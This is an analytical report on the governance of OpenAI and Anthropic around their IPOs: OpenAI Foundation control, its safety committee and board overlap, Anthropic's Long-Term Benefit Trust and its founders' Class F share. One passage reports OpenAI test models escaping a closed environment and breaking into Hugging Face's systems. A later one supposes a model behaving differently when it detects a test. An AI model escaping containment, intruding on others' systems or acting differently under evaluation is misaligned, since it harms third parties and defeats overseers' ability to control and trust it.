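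If delaying a risky model for three months would cost $5 billion in sales, OpenAI's directors are not allowed to count the money as a loss to stockholders. They might still consider it for another reason, because OpenAI has long argued that its mission requires enormous sums of money. A director could sincerely say that the lost sales would have paid for research the mission depends on, or that a delay would let a less careful competitor get ahead. The rule stops directors from releasing the model for the stockholders' sake, but it does not require them to be cautious.

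Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts, told Fortune that neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, so "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". Jesse Fried, of Harvard, thinks the omission matters little, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety and the Foundation keeps its veto. Fried is right that the duty survives, but Ebrahim's point applies to anyone who has to prove a breach, because "benefits all of humanity" gives a court much less to measure a decision against than a promise of safety would.

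The agreement does not define "safety and security issues" either, though the term includes every decision that members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee make in that role. Beyond that, it is unclear who settles borderline cases. Refusing to release a dangerous model is plainly a safety decision, but cutting safety researchers' computing power could be a safety decision or a budget one. If the board classifies each decision, it can avoid the strict rule by calling something a product or budget question. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering lobbying, where a company's profits and its mission can easily conflict.

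The committee has the most concrete power in the agreement. It belongs to the Foundation, and its chair cannot be a director of the company. The chair, Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

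OpenAI has not published that contract or the September 2024 board resolution that lists the committee's powers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the approval right extends to models that OpenAI trains and uses internally. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A power to halt releases cannot prevent harm that a model does before anyone proposes to release it. But the committee also oversees "model development", so it may well have had authority over those tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures.

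The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. He said that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that the company had not pushed back. This suggests the committee has real influence, but nobody has disclosed which models it delayed or for how long. A week's delay to a minor release would be little evidence of what happens when billions of dollars are at stake.

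Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. The committee's members are part-time directors of the Foundation who must oversee a company with thousands of employees. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The agreement entitles the Foundation to free staff and technology from the company, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee needs more staff, the Foundation can therefore provide them without anyone else's permission.

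### What a listing could change, and who must agree

The California agreement has no expiry date and does not mention an IPO, so a listing by itself would leave all its terms in force. Delaware obtained nearly the same terms. The table shows who could change the main ones.

| Term | Who must agree to a change | Notice to California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's right to appoint directors | The Foundation, which may also give up its Class N stock | 21 days |
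| OpenAI Group's mission | The Foundation, in writing | 21 days |
| Mission-only rule on safety and security | The Foundation, in writing, and probably the attorneys general, who made the rule a condition | No set period |
| New stock that votes on directors | The Foundation, in writing, with an exception for some Class B stock | 21 days if it materially reduces Class N rights |
| Safety committee's authority | The Foundation, plus the company for the contract between them | Advance notice, no set period |
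| Foundation's ordinary shares | The Foundation | None specified |
| The California agreement itself | The Foundation and the attorney general, in writing | Not applicable |

Because the agreement requires only notice, not consent, Bonta's office would have to go to court to stop a proposed change. It would have 21 days to study the change and could hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The agreement also lets the Foundation's board decide to give up its Class N stock, which would probably count as a change of control and require the same notice. The directors would then have to explain how giving up control of OpenAI served the charity, and an attorney general could sue them if the explanation was poor.

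A contract between a private company and an investor often ends automatically when the company goes public. Perhaps for that reason, Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will remain in force after an IPO. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, told WIRED in May 2026 that the company will keep its structure after listing. He argued that a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit can consider its effects on society and does not have to put shareholder value above everything else. His statement does not bind OpenAI, which could also keep the structure he described while loosening particular terms.

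Fried predicts that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement, and he assumes that they might say yes. "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants," he told Gioino in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026).

Formally, OpenAI would be in a weak position to ask for an amendment. In 2025 it needed the attorneys general not to object, and it accepted 20 conditions in return. California can now keep those conditions by doing nothing. But OpenAI could bargain by offering to keep or expand its presence in the state, or by threatening to reduce it. The agreement's first commitment is to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California, and its preamble mentions thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in economic impact. OpenAI might also get much of what it wanted without an amendment if the two attorneys general accepted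 a narrow reading of "safety and security issues". Outsiders might never hear of it, because OpenAI's meetings with the attorneys general are private.

Exchange rules add little to these arrangements. If the Foundation alone chooses the directors, OpenAI would probably list as a controlled company, one in which a single holder or group has over half the votes for directors. Controlled companies can opt out of some exchange rules on independent directors. But OpenAI has promised the attorneys general that a majority of its directors will be independent, and every member of its audit, pay and nominating committees must be independent.

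### Nearly the same people on both boards

Almost every change in the table requires the Foundation's consent. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so when the Foundation reviews the company's conduct, most of its directors are reviewing their own decisions.

In theory, the two roles carry different duties. Altman must serve the charity's mission and its beneficiaries as a director of the Foundation, but as a director of the company he must balance the mission against the stockholders' interests, except on safety and security. If the company's board wanted to issue new voting stock to attract a large investor, nine people could approve the plan as company directors and then meet the same day, as a majority of the Foundation's board, to decide whether the charity should consent. Not For Private Gain argues that even conscientious directors would struggle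 to keep the roles apart, and that if they are mainly loyal to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint the company's board is "effectively meaningless". That power would then mostly protect the current directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

OpenAI says the boards overlap so that the mission and commercial success advance together, and "to avoid fragmented governance". This reasoning has some merit, because a separate board that met a few times a year would depend on the company's managers for information, and two boards with different members could deadlock over an urgent decision. OpenAI has agreed to give directors who serve on both boards annual training on their separate duties. The company's compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so the charity's directors learn about their duty to the charity partly from an employee of the company they oversee.

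The attorneys general required a second Foundation director, in addition to Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring. On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. The California agreement refers to a "current" Foundation director, which suggests that the parties expected an existing director to leave the company's board. The Foundation instead added a new director, and the nine directors who sat on both boards kept both seats.

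The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the restructuring published in October 2026, calls this the "bare minimum" and notes that nine of eleven directors still have divided duties. Christiano's appointment matters more than that ratio suggests because he also joined the Safety and Security Committee, which is smaller than the board and can halt a release. The two directors with no duty to the company's stockholders cannot outvote the other nine on the full board, but they have much more weight on the committee.

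Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. The *Report Card* cites OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, hold personal stakes. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. In July, OpenAI added the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and Not For Private Gain points out that the companies they run are OpenAI customers. The company's board decides for itself whether such ties compromise a director's independence. CalMatters asked OpenAI what safeguards would protect the Foundation's independence, and OpenAI did not respond (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

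Fried, looking at the overlap from the investors' side, told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board and that its members are "probably not going to do anything crazy". The directors who reassure investors are therefore the same ones whose independence the critics doubt. Fried is concerned about their successors, who will inherit the Foundation's legal powers and could use them in ways that neither Altman nor the shareholders expect. The nonprofit's directors fired Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days. A listed company's shares might trade for decades, and the Class N stock does not guarantee that the Foundation will always agree with management.

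### California's continuing investigation

Bonta's office still had an open investigation into OpenAI after it signed the agreement. Aguilar and Bracy reported in July 2026 that the office had disclosed this to EyesOnOpenAI in response to a public records request. A month earlier, the office had refused to give WIRED its recent communications with OpenAI, citing laws that shield investigative and certain other files. In September, it announced that it was investigating the Hugging Face incident. It is unclear whether this is a separate investigation, and an investigation does not show that OpenAI broke the agreement.

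For a listing, the main question is what the attorneys general could do about a breach. They can ask a court to enforce the agreement. Not For Private Gain argues that they could also act against Foundation directors who fail to remove company directors who are undermining the mission, or who allow the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. This power is largely untested, and the California attorney general's office, which supervises every charity in the state, has limited time to examine the details of model testing.

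The agreement also requires OpenAI to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Delaware law requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. OpenAI had not published a report by September 2026, but the first year was not due to end until late October. Not For Private Gain calls for the reports to cover when the safety committee used its powers and how directors handle their two roles, but the agreement does not require either.

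### Whether the Foundation got fair value

The nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the caps and received 26 percent of the company, plus a warrant that entitles it to more shares later if the share price rises far enough. Critics think it should have received much more. The blogger Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he thinks a fair exchange would have left it with more than half of the shares. At a valuation of $500 billion, half would have been worth $250 billion, which is $120 billion more than the Foundation's 26 percent.

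OpenAI has not disclosed the old caps in full, but invented figures can illustrate why the two sides disagree. Suppose that payouts to investors and employees were capped at a combined $1 trillion, and that the nonprofit also had an ordinary stake of 2 percent, as the press reported in 2023. If OpenAI eventually paid out $800 billion, the nonprofit would have received $16 billion under the old structure, compared with $208 billion from a 26 percent stake now. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received at least $4 trillion under the old structure, compared with $1.3 trillion now. The new deal is therefore better for the Foundation unless OpenAI becomes the most valuable company in history. OpenAI's own forecasts about AGI point toward that outcome, which makes the critics' argument harder for the company to dismiss.

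OpenAI addresses this with the warrant, which gives the Foundation "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. For a company that starts at $500 billion, a tenfold rise means a value of roughly $5 trillion, before allowing for new shares. The warrant therefore pays in the cases where the old claim was worth most, but OpenAI has not said how many shares it covers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap it closes. It also gives the Foundation a financial reason to favor fast growth, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the safety committee's decisions on releasing models.

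Critics also dispute the process. Aguilar and Bracy write that no independent appraiser confirmed that the price was fair. OpenAI replies that independent financial advisers helped the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. All but one of those directors were about to join the new company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice hired its own adviser, the investment bank Moelis, and one of Jennings's three aims was fair financial treatment of the nonprofit. The critics therefore understate how much scrutiny the deal received. But Delaware's announcement contains no valuation, and California's decision not to object relied on OpenAI's representation that the terms were "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view".

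Aguilar and Bracy warn that a court or regulator could still order the company to transfer more equity to the Foundation. No court has done so, and such an order would be harder to justify once the public had bought shares on the existing terms. Those shareholders would bear part of the cost. Moving another 5 percent of a $1.25 trillion company to the Foundation would cost the other owners about $62 billion and would not change the Foundation's power to appoint directors.

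## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, like the OpenAI Foundation, influences its company by choosing directors. The Trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors, and one of those choices can require further approval, while the Foundation appoints OpenAI's entire board. Unlike the Foundation, the Trust has no claim on its company's value, makes no grants and does not answer to an attorney general.

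### A trust without beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, one person looks after property for another. A mother might leave a house to her brother to manage until her daughter turns 25. The brother is the trustee and the daughter is the beneficiary, and if he sells the house and spends the money, she can sue him. Courts traditionally refused to uphold most private trusts without a beneficiary, because nobody could enforce the terms. Charitable trusts were the main exception, since the state could enforce them.

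The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law (title 12, section 3556) allows to serve a purpose instead of a person. It holds Anthropic's Class T stock, which carries votes on directors. When Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, it said the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly strikes the balance required of a public benefit corporation.

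If the Trust existed for Anthropic's investors, its trustees would owe loyalty to the same people ordinary directors already serve, which would defeat the purpose of this design. "Humanity" is too indefinite to be the beneficiary of a private trust. A charity could have served humanity, as OpenAI's does, but an attorney general would have supervised it.

Someone must still be able to enforce a purpose trust. The lawyers who designed Anthropic's wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the company can enforce it, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. They did not specify the share or the holding period. If the trustees neglected the mission, the parties with a right to sue them would be the company they oversee and its long-term investors, who have more to gain from suing trustees for being too strict than for neglecting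 the mission.

The trustees' purpose also includes stockholders' financial interests, so they have to weigh returns alongside the mission. OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety. An Anthropic trustee who wanted to elect directors in order to shut down a profitable business would need to explain how that balanced the mission with stockholders' interests.

### From one director of five to four of seven

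An early version of the Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in the documents for Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to rework the structure with outside lawyers. Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023, when its third large round closed. The Trust would at first choose one of the company's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised set amounts of money. It would choose a majority within four years, however much Anthropic had raised. Anthropic wanted a gradual start so that it could correct an experimental design, and because it thought a young company works best with few overseers.

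The Trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, in May 2024. A year later it chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who also worked in Donald Trump's first White House, joined the board in February 2026. Anthropic did not say in its announcement who had picked him, but the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) concludes by elimination in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the Trust did. Anthropic did credit the Trust with the next appointment, of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By then the board had grown to seven seats, and the Trust's directors held four of them.

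That majority lasted until May 2026, when Kreps resigned, presumably over a conflict of interest, according to loops. His seat was still empty when Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October. For those five months, the Trust's directors held three of the six filled seats, and the others belonged to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, its president, Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Under the charter that loops examined in early October, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The Trust's directors would therefore have lost a vote on a model release if the other three had opposed them.

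In the S-1, Anthropic describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. This phrase counts empty seats, so when one of the Trust's seats is vacant, its directors may not be a majority of those actually serving. The Trust can fill such a vacancy, and loops thought it should promptly fill the seat that was vacant.

### The seat that needs further approval

According to the S-1's cover page, the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors. That authority is limited for one "designated" seat among the four. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's report on the filing, the board's nominating committee can refuse the Trust's choice for that seat and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. It can do the same if the Trust tries to remove the designated director without cause, meaning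 without alleging misconduct.

The Trust can therefore fill three of the seven seats on its own, one short of a majority. To fill a fourth, it needs a candidate whom the committee or the employees will accept.

Suppose the trustees lose confidence in the designated director because that director voted to release a model that had done badly in safety tests. Voting for a release is not misconduct, so removing the director would probably count as removal without cause. The nominating committee could object, and the employees would decide whether the director stayed. The trustees could remove a director from any of the other three seats without asking anybody.

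Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's top executives, sits on the nominating committee, which the company need not reserve for independent directors because it is a controlled company. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the S-1, that status comes from the Trust's power over the board. The Trust's power therefore allows her to help decide whether to contest the Trust's fourth choice.

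There is a reasonable case for such a check. Without it, a handful of trustees whom nobody outside the Trust elects could choose most of the board of a company worth about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's employees also know more about its safety work than any outside investor, and many of them joined because of the mission. But they own shares too, and they work for the executives the board supervises.

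OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the obvious precedent for employees influencing a board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors brought Sam Altman back within four days, and that most of the directors who had fired him were on their way out. OpenAI's staff had this influence without a formal vote. Anthropic's employees could have a formal vote on one seat, and they could also threaten to leave if they disliked what the Trust did with the others.

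### The trustees

The Trust has five seats for voting trustees, plus an administrative trustee in Delaware whose narrow job is to keep the Trust under that state's law. Anthropic's board chose the first five voting trustees after a year-long search. Nine people have served since 2023.

| Trustee | Background | Served |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health; runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
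| Jason Matheny | Security and technology policy; ran the RAND Corporation | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Global development; ran the nonprofit Evidence Action | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Nonprofit management; ran Effective Ventures US | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security; runs the Center for a New American Security | Since June 2025 |
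| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law; former justice of California's Supreme Court | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics; former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysics; former dean of science at Harvard | Since October 2026 |

Trustees serve one-year terms. They elect their own successors, as the boards of many nonprofit hospitals do, but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. This consultation lets the company comment on every candidate but not veto any. The short terms let the trustees drop a colleague who does little. They also mean that a trustee who regularly clashes with the company will need, within a year, the support of the other trustees, who have heard the company's side.

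Trustees may not have a financial stake in Anthropic, so they can be paid a fee for their work but not in company shares. This rule does not restrict which jobs they take afterwards. Cuéllar left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that the prospect of the job affected Cuéllar's conduct as a trustee, but a trustee who might like to work for Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its management. Cuéllar's seat was the only vacancy on the Trust when the S-1 was published, so both the Trust and the board were one member short going into the IPO.

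The S-1 lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees are supposed to have, ahead of national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, was the clearest example of a trustee with AI safety expertise, but he left in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. None of the four trustees serving in late October had made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

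Anthropic could reply that the trustees' job is to choose directors, not evaluate AI models. Bernanke's experience of running a powerful institution in a crisis may be more useful for that job than having published machine learning papers. Stubbs is used to judging technical claims outside astrophysics as a member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense and technology. The trustees can also ask the company for information and resources, which could include expert help.

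The trustees have to know when a director is failing, which is hard without technical expertise. If Anthropic's researchers reported that a new model behaves differently when it detects a test, a specialist might see a reason to stop the release, while a layperson would have to rely on somebody's explanation, most likely the company's. The directors the Trust chose have the same problem. In October the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of whom has a background in AI research. Narasimhan does have other relevant experience. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, which companies cannot sell until a regulator accepts the evidence that they are safe.

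### Whether the Trust can stop a decision

The Trust's strongest power is to elect and remove directors. It also has a right to advance notice of certain actions that could materially change the company, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. A separate agreement entitles the trustees to any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose, although Anthropic may withhold confidential customer information or refuse a request that would cost far more than it is worth. The trustees also advise the board and management, and they had a part in the decision to limit the release of Anthropic's Mythos model.

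Under the prospectus, the Trust does not manage Anthropic or set its strategy, and Class T stock has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. This is consistent with Anthropic's 2023 statement that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Anthropic wanted the Trust to focus on extreme events, for example by making sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to release them first.

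Some press reports credit the Trust with more than the power to elect directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can fill the board and block important decisions. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) describes one major formal power, electing a board majority, and the prospectus supports this account. Anthropic may have encouraged the broader reading by describing the Trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" when it announced Bernanke's appointment.

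The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the Trust can sometimes stop a decision by working through directors. If Anthropic agreed to give a foreign partner a copy of its most capable model, for example, the trustees would receive notice and could ask for the security plans. If they disliked the plans, they could tell the board, and most boards would listen to people who can replace them. If the board went ahead anyway, the trustees could remove three of their directors at once and elect others, and try to replace the fourth.

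Each step takes time, and the company decides how quickly to move. The new directors would have to inform themselves before voting. They would also owe their duties to Anthropic and its stockholders, so the trustees could choose people who seemed likely to refuse the deal but could not order them to. The Trust has a fair chance of stopping a transfer that takes a month to complete, but almost no chance of stopping a model release that the company decides on in an afternoon, unless the directors already share the trustees' view. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is better suited to such cases because it can halt a release directly.

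There is one decision that the Trust could block outright, according to loops. Under the charter as it stood in early October, nobody could convert the Class T stock into ordinary stock without the Trust's consent. (Stockholders have other ways to change the Trust, which depend on the founders' votes and on large majorities.)

### The claim that the Trust was powerless

In 2024, critics argued that the Trust might have no real power. They relied mainly on Anthropic's announcement, the lawyers' article and some press coverage, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. Anthropic had disclosed that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but not how large, and a few big investors might have been able to reach them. It also had not announced whether the Trust had elected the director it was due to elect in the autumn of 2023.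 The critics reasoned that publishing the terms would do Anthropic little harm unless they were embarrassing. They added that stockholders might never need to use their override, because trustees who knew about it might avoid provoking them.

Anthropic now publicly names its directors and trustees. As a listed company, it must report a director's arrival or departure within four business days. The rule doesn't cover trustees, so a change among them could still go unannounced for longer.

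The complaint about late appointments has held up well. Kreps arrived more than six months after the date that press reports had given for the Trust's first director. The Trust had only three trustees from April 2024 to June 2025, and later left Kreps's seat empty for at least five months while the company prepared its IPO. A shortage of candidates might explain some of this, since few people are qualified, free of conflicts and willing to supervise an AI company without owning any of it. But the Trust's main power is to fill board seats, so it loses much of its influence when it fills them slowly.

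The Trust's terms stayed secret until shortly before the IPO. On 7 October, loops wrote that the trust agreement was still not public, and on 22 October Bilanz described the terms as undisclosed. The S-1 followed four days later and partly confirmed the critics' suspicion by showing real limits on the Trust. One limit is the designated seat, and another, in Mowshowitz's reading, is that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

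loops raised a further worry about a voting agreement to which the Trust appears to be a party. Such an agreement can commit its signatories to vote for particular people, so it might have bound the Trust to elect certain directors. Private companies' voting agreements usually end when the company lists, which makes this less of a concern than it was in October.

The point about timid trustees is the hardest to test. There is no public record of the Trust removing a director or openly opposing the company. The trustees may have agreed with Anthropic's decisions, changed some of them in private, or kept quiet to protect their position, and outsiders could not tell which. The directors they have chosen are mostly experienced executives of large companies, the sort of people investors might have picked themselves. This is consistent with the trustees being cautious, though such directors may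 also be the best able to stand up to a chief executive.

The Trust can replace three of Anthropic's seven directors on its own, and possibly a fourth. Since directors hire and fire the chief executive, calling the Trust powerless is now too strong, though it was a fair suspicion in 2024. The Trust still has no quick way to act on a single decision.

### What the IPO changed

The Trust kept its right to elect a majority of the board after the listing. People who bought Class A shares in November vote only on the other three directors, and the founders' company has 50.1 percent of that vote. The trustees still choose their own successors.

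The check on the designated seat appears to be new. loops's description of the charter three weeks before the S-1 does not mention it, and the employees' Class E stock, which can vote on only a few matters, did not exist until the offering closed. If it is new, the Trust could choose all four of its directors freely while Anthropic was private, and accepted a limit on one of them when the company went public.

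Under the S-1, the Trust's Class T stock also loses its economic rights, which the Trust's lawyers described in 2023 as very small. A charter amendment in September 2026 had already merged the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one, apparently without affecting its votes.

The change to the other three seats may matter more in practice. Before the IPO, common stockholders elected two directors and investors with voting preferred stock elected one, Razavi. Anthropic created the investors' seat in 2023, together with the Trust, so that investors would always be represented on the board. Now the founders can elect all three directors. Investors will have no director of their own, and if the Trust's directors disagree with the rest of the board, they will be opposing directors the founders chose.

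Once most of Anthropic's founders have left and their special stock has lapsed, the board will split into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors will come up for election each year. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point on. The S-1 also covers the possibility that the Class T stock passes to someone with no commitment to the mission. In that case, KSL reports, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but the new owner would choose most of the directors.

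## The founders' 50.1 percent vote and the power to override the Trust

The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and seven of the company's founders now decide who fills the other three seats. They hold this power through a single share of Class F stock, which Anthropic issued just before the IPO closed. The share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. When Weinberg and Pau reported on the plan in August, their sources described it as a way to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before.

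### Five classes of stock

Anthropic calls its structure "novel" on the first page of the S-1. Only two of its five classes of stock give their holders a claim on the company's money.

| Class | Holder | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Full | One per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires a vote |
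| F | The founders' company (one share) | None | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes four directors, with limits on one seat |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that it would be a mistake to add the powers of Class T and Class F together, because they apply to separate votes. The founders' Class F share has no vote on the Trust's four directors, and the Trust's Class T share does not count in the general vote.

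Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of Anthropic through Class N stock. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake to pension funds, the funds could vote, but they would share 49.9 percent of the vote with all other Class A holders, and the founders would still have 50.1 percent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the S-1's exhibits cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent. The final prospectus puts the stake at 14.6 percent, so the cap presumably uses a different measure.

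Business partners have other ways to influence Anthropic. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner describes supplier contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent, but cautions that these rights don't prove that a supplier has used them to apply pressure. If holding back a model would make Anthropic miss a revenue target, the funding condition could matter more than any vote at an annual meeting.

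### How the founders' share works

The Founder LLC holds the Class F share. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. According to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member, although the prospectus acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder. Anthropic said it is "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", as quoted in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

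Before a stockholder vote, the seven members decide by majority how to cast the 50.1 percent share, so any four can direct all of it over the objections of the other three.

If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which in effect lets the Class A holders decide. Seven people voting yes or no always produce a majority, so a deadlock requires an abstention or a vacancy. Suppose three founders support a merger, three oppose it and the seventh abstains. If 70 percent of the Class A votes favor the merger, the Class F share adds about 35 percentage points in favor and 15 against, and the merger passes with 70 percent of the total vote.

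A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for cause, according to a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Only the remaining founders count toward the majority, so the number of votes needed falls as members leave, from three when there are five members to two when there are three.

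Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Class F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the company for 90 days. Reuters's account of the draft refers to founders "or their successors". If the final terms let a departing founder pass on a membership, the share could outlast the people Anthropic created it for. Neither account mentions a fixed end date, and Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic "indefinitely".

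The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, roughly 1.4 percent of the company, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of this stake. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98 percent and still keep a say over the Class F share. If all seven did so, they would together own about 0.2 percent of Anthropic and still have 50.1 percent of the general vote. Founders who give shares to charity do not always give up the votes attached to them. The exhibits show that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

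### An election that investors cannot win

The charter fixes the founders' vote as a percentage, so the Class F share's vote count rises and falls with the number of Class A shares. With 10 billion Class A shares outstanding, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another 10 billion Class A shares to buy a competitor, the Class F share would have about 20.08 billion. Unlike ordinary founders' shares with ten votes each, it doesn't lose influence when the company issues a lot of new voting stock.

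Suppose a group of pension funds thinks Anthropic spends too much on safety testing and nominates a candidate for one of the three seats outside the Trust's control. Even if every Class A share votes for her, she loses to the founders' candidate by 49.9 percent to 50.1 percent. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

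Outside investors could not cast the full 49.9 percent against united founders, because some of those votes belong to the founders. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund hold about a third of the company in Class N stock, which leaves at most about 11 billion Class A shares. The founders own about 1.7 billion of those, which adds about 7 percentage points to their 50.1 percent. Outside shareholders therefore have at most about 43 percent of the general vote, and many small shareholders never vote.

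### Who can change or abolish the Trust

In 2023 Anthropic did not disclose how large a majority of stockholders was needed to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracked AI companies' safety practices, obtained the charter from the State of Delaware in 2024 and published the numbers in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could approve a change in either of two ways, and both became harder in November 2025.

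| Period | Approval by separate groups | Or approval in a combined vote |
|---|---|---|
| Until November 2025 | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, a majority of the Series A preferred stock, and a majority of the other voting preferred stock | 75 percent |
| From November 2025 | 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock, 50 percent of the Series A preferred stock, and 75 percent of the other voting preferred stock | 85 percent |

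Investors in private rounds usually buy preferred stock, and the Series A came from Anthropic's first large round in 2021. The Trust's Class T votes did not count in the combined vote. After November 2025, investors with a little over 15 percent of the votes could therefore block the combined-vote route. Two founders could probably block the other route. If seven founders had equal holdings and two refused, the remaining five would have only 71 percent of the founders' stock.

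Three-quarters of the board also had to approve a change. On a board of seven, that means six directors, so at least three of the four elected by the Trust would have had to vote to weaken it.

AI Lab Watch spotted a possible contradiction in the charter. These thresholds implied that stockholders could change the Trust's powers, but another article of the charter seemed to forbid Anthropic from weakening Class T while the Trust held it. loops, who read the amended charter in October 2026, found no provision that let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T stock required both the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. loops inferred that any way to dismantle the Trust without its consent had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

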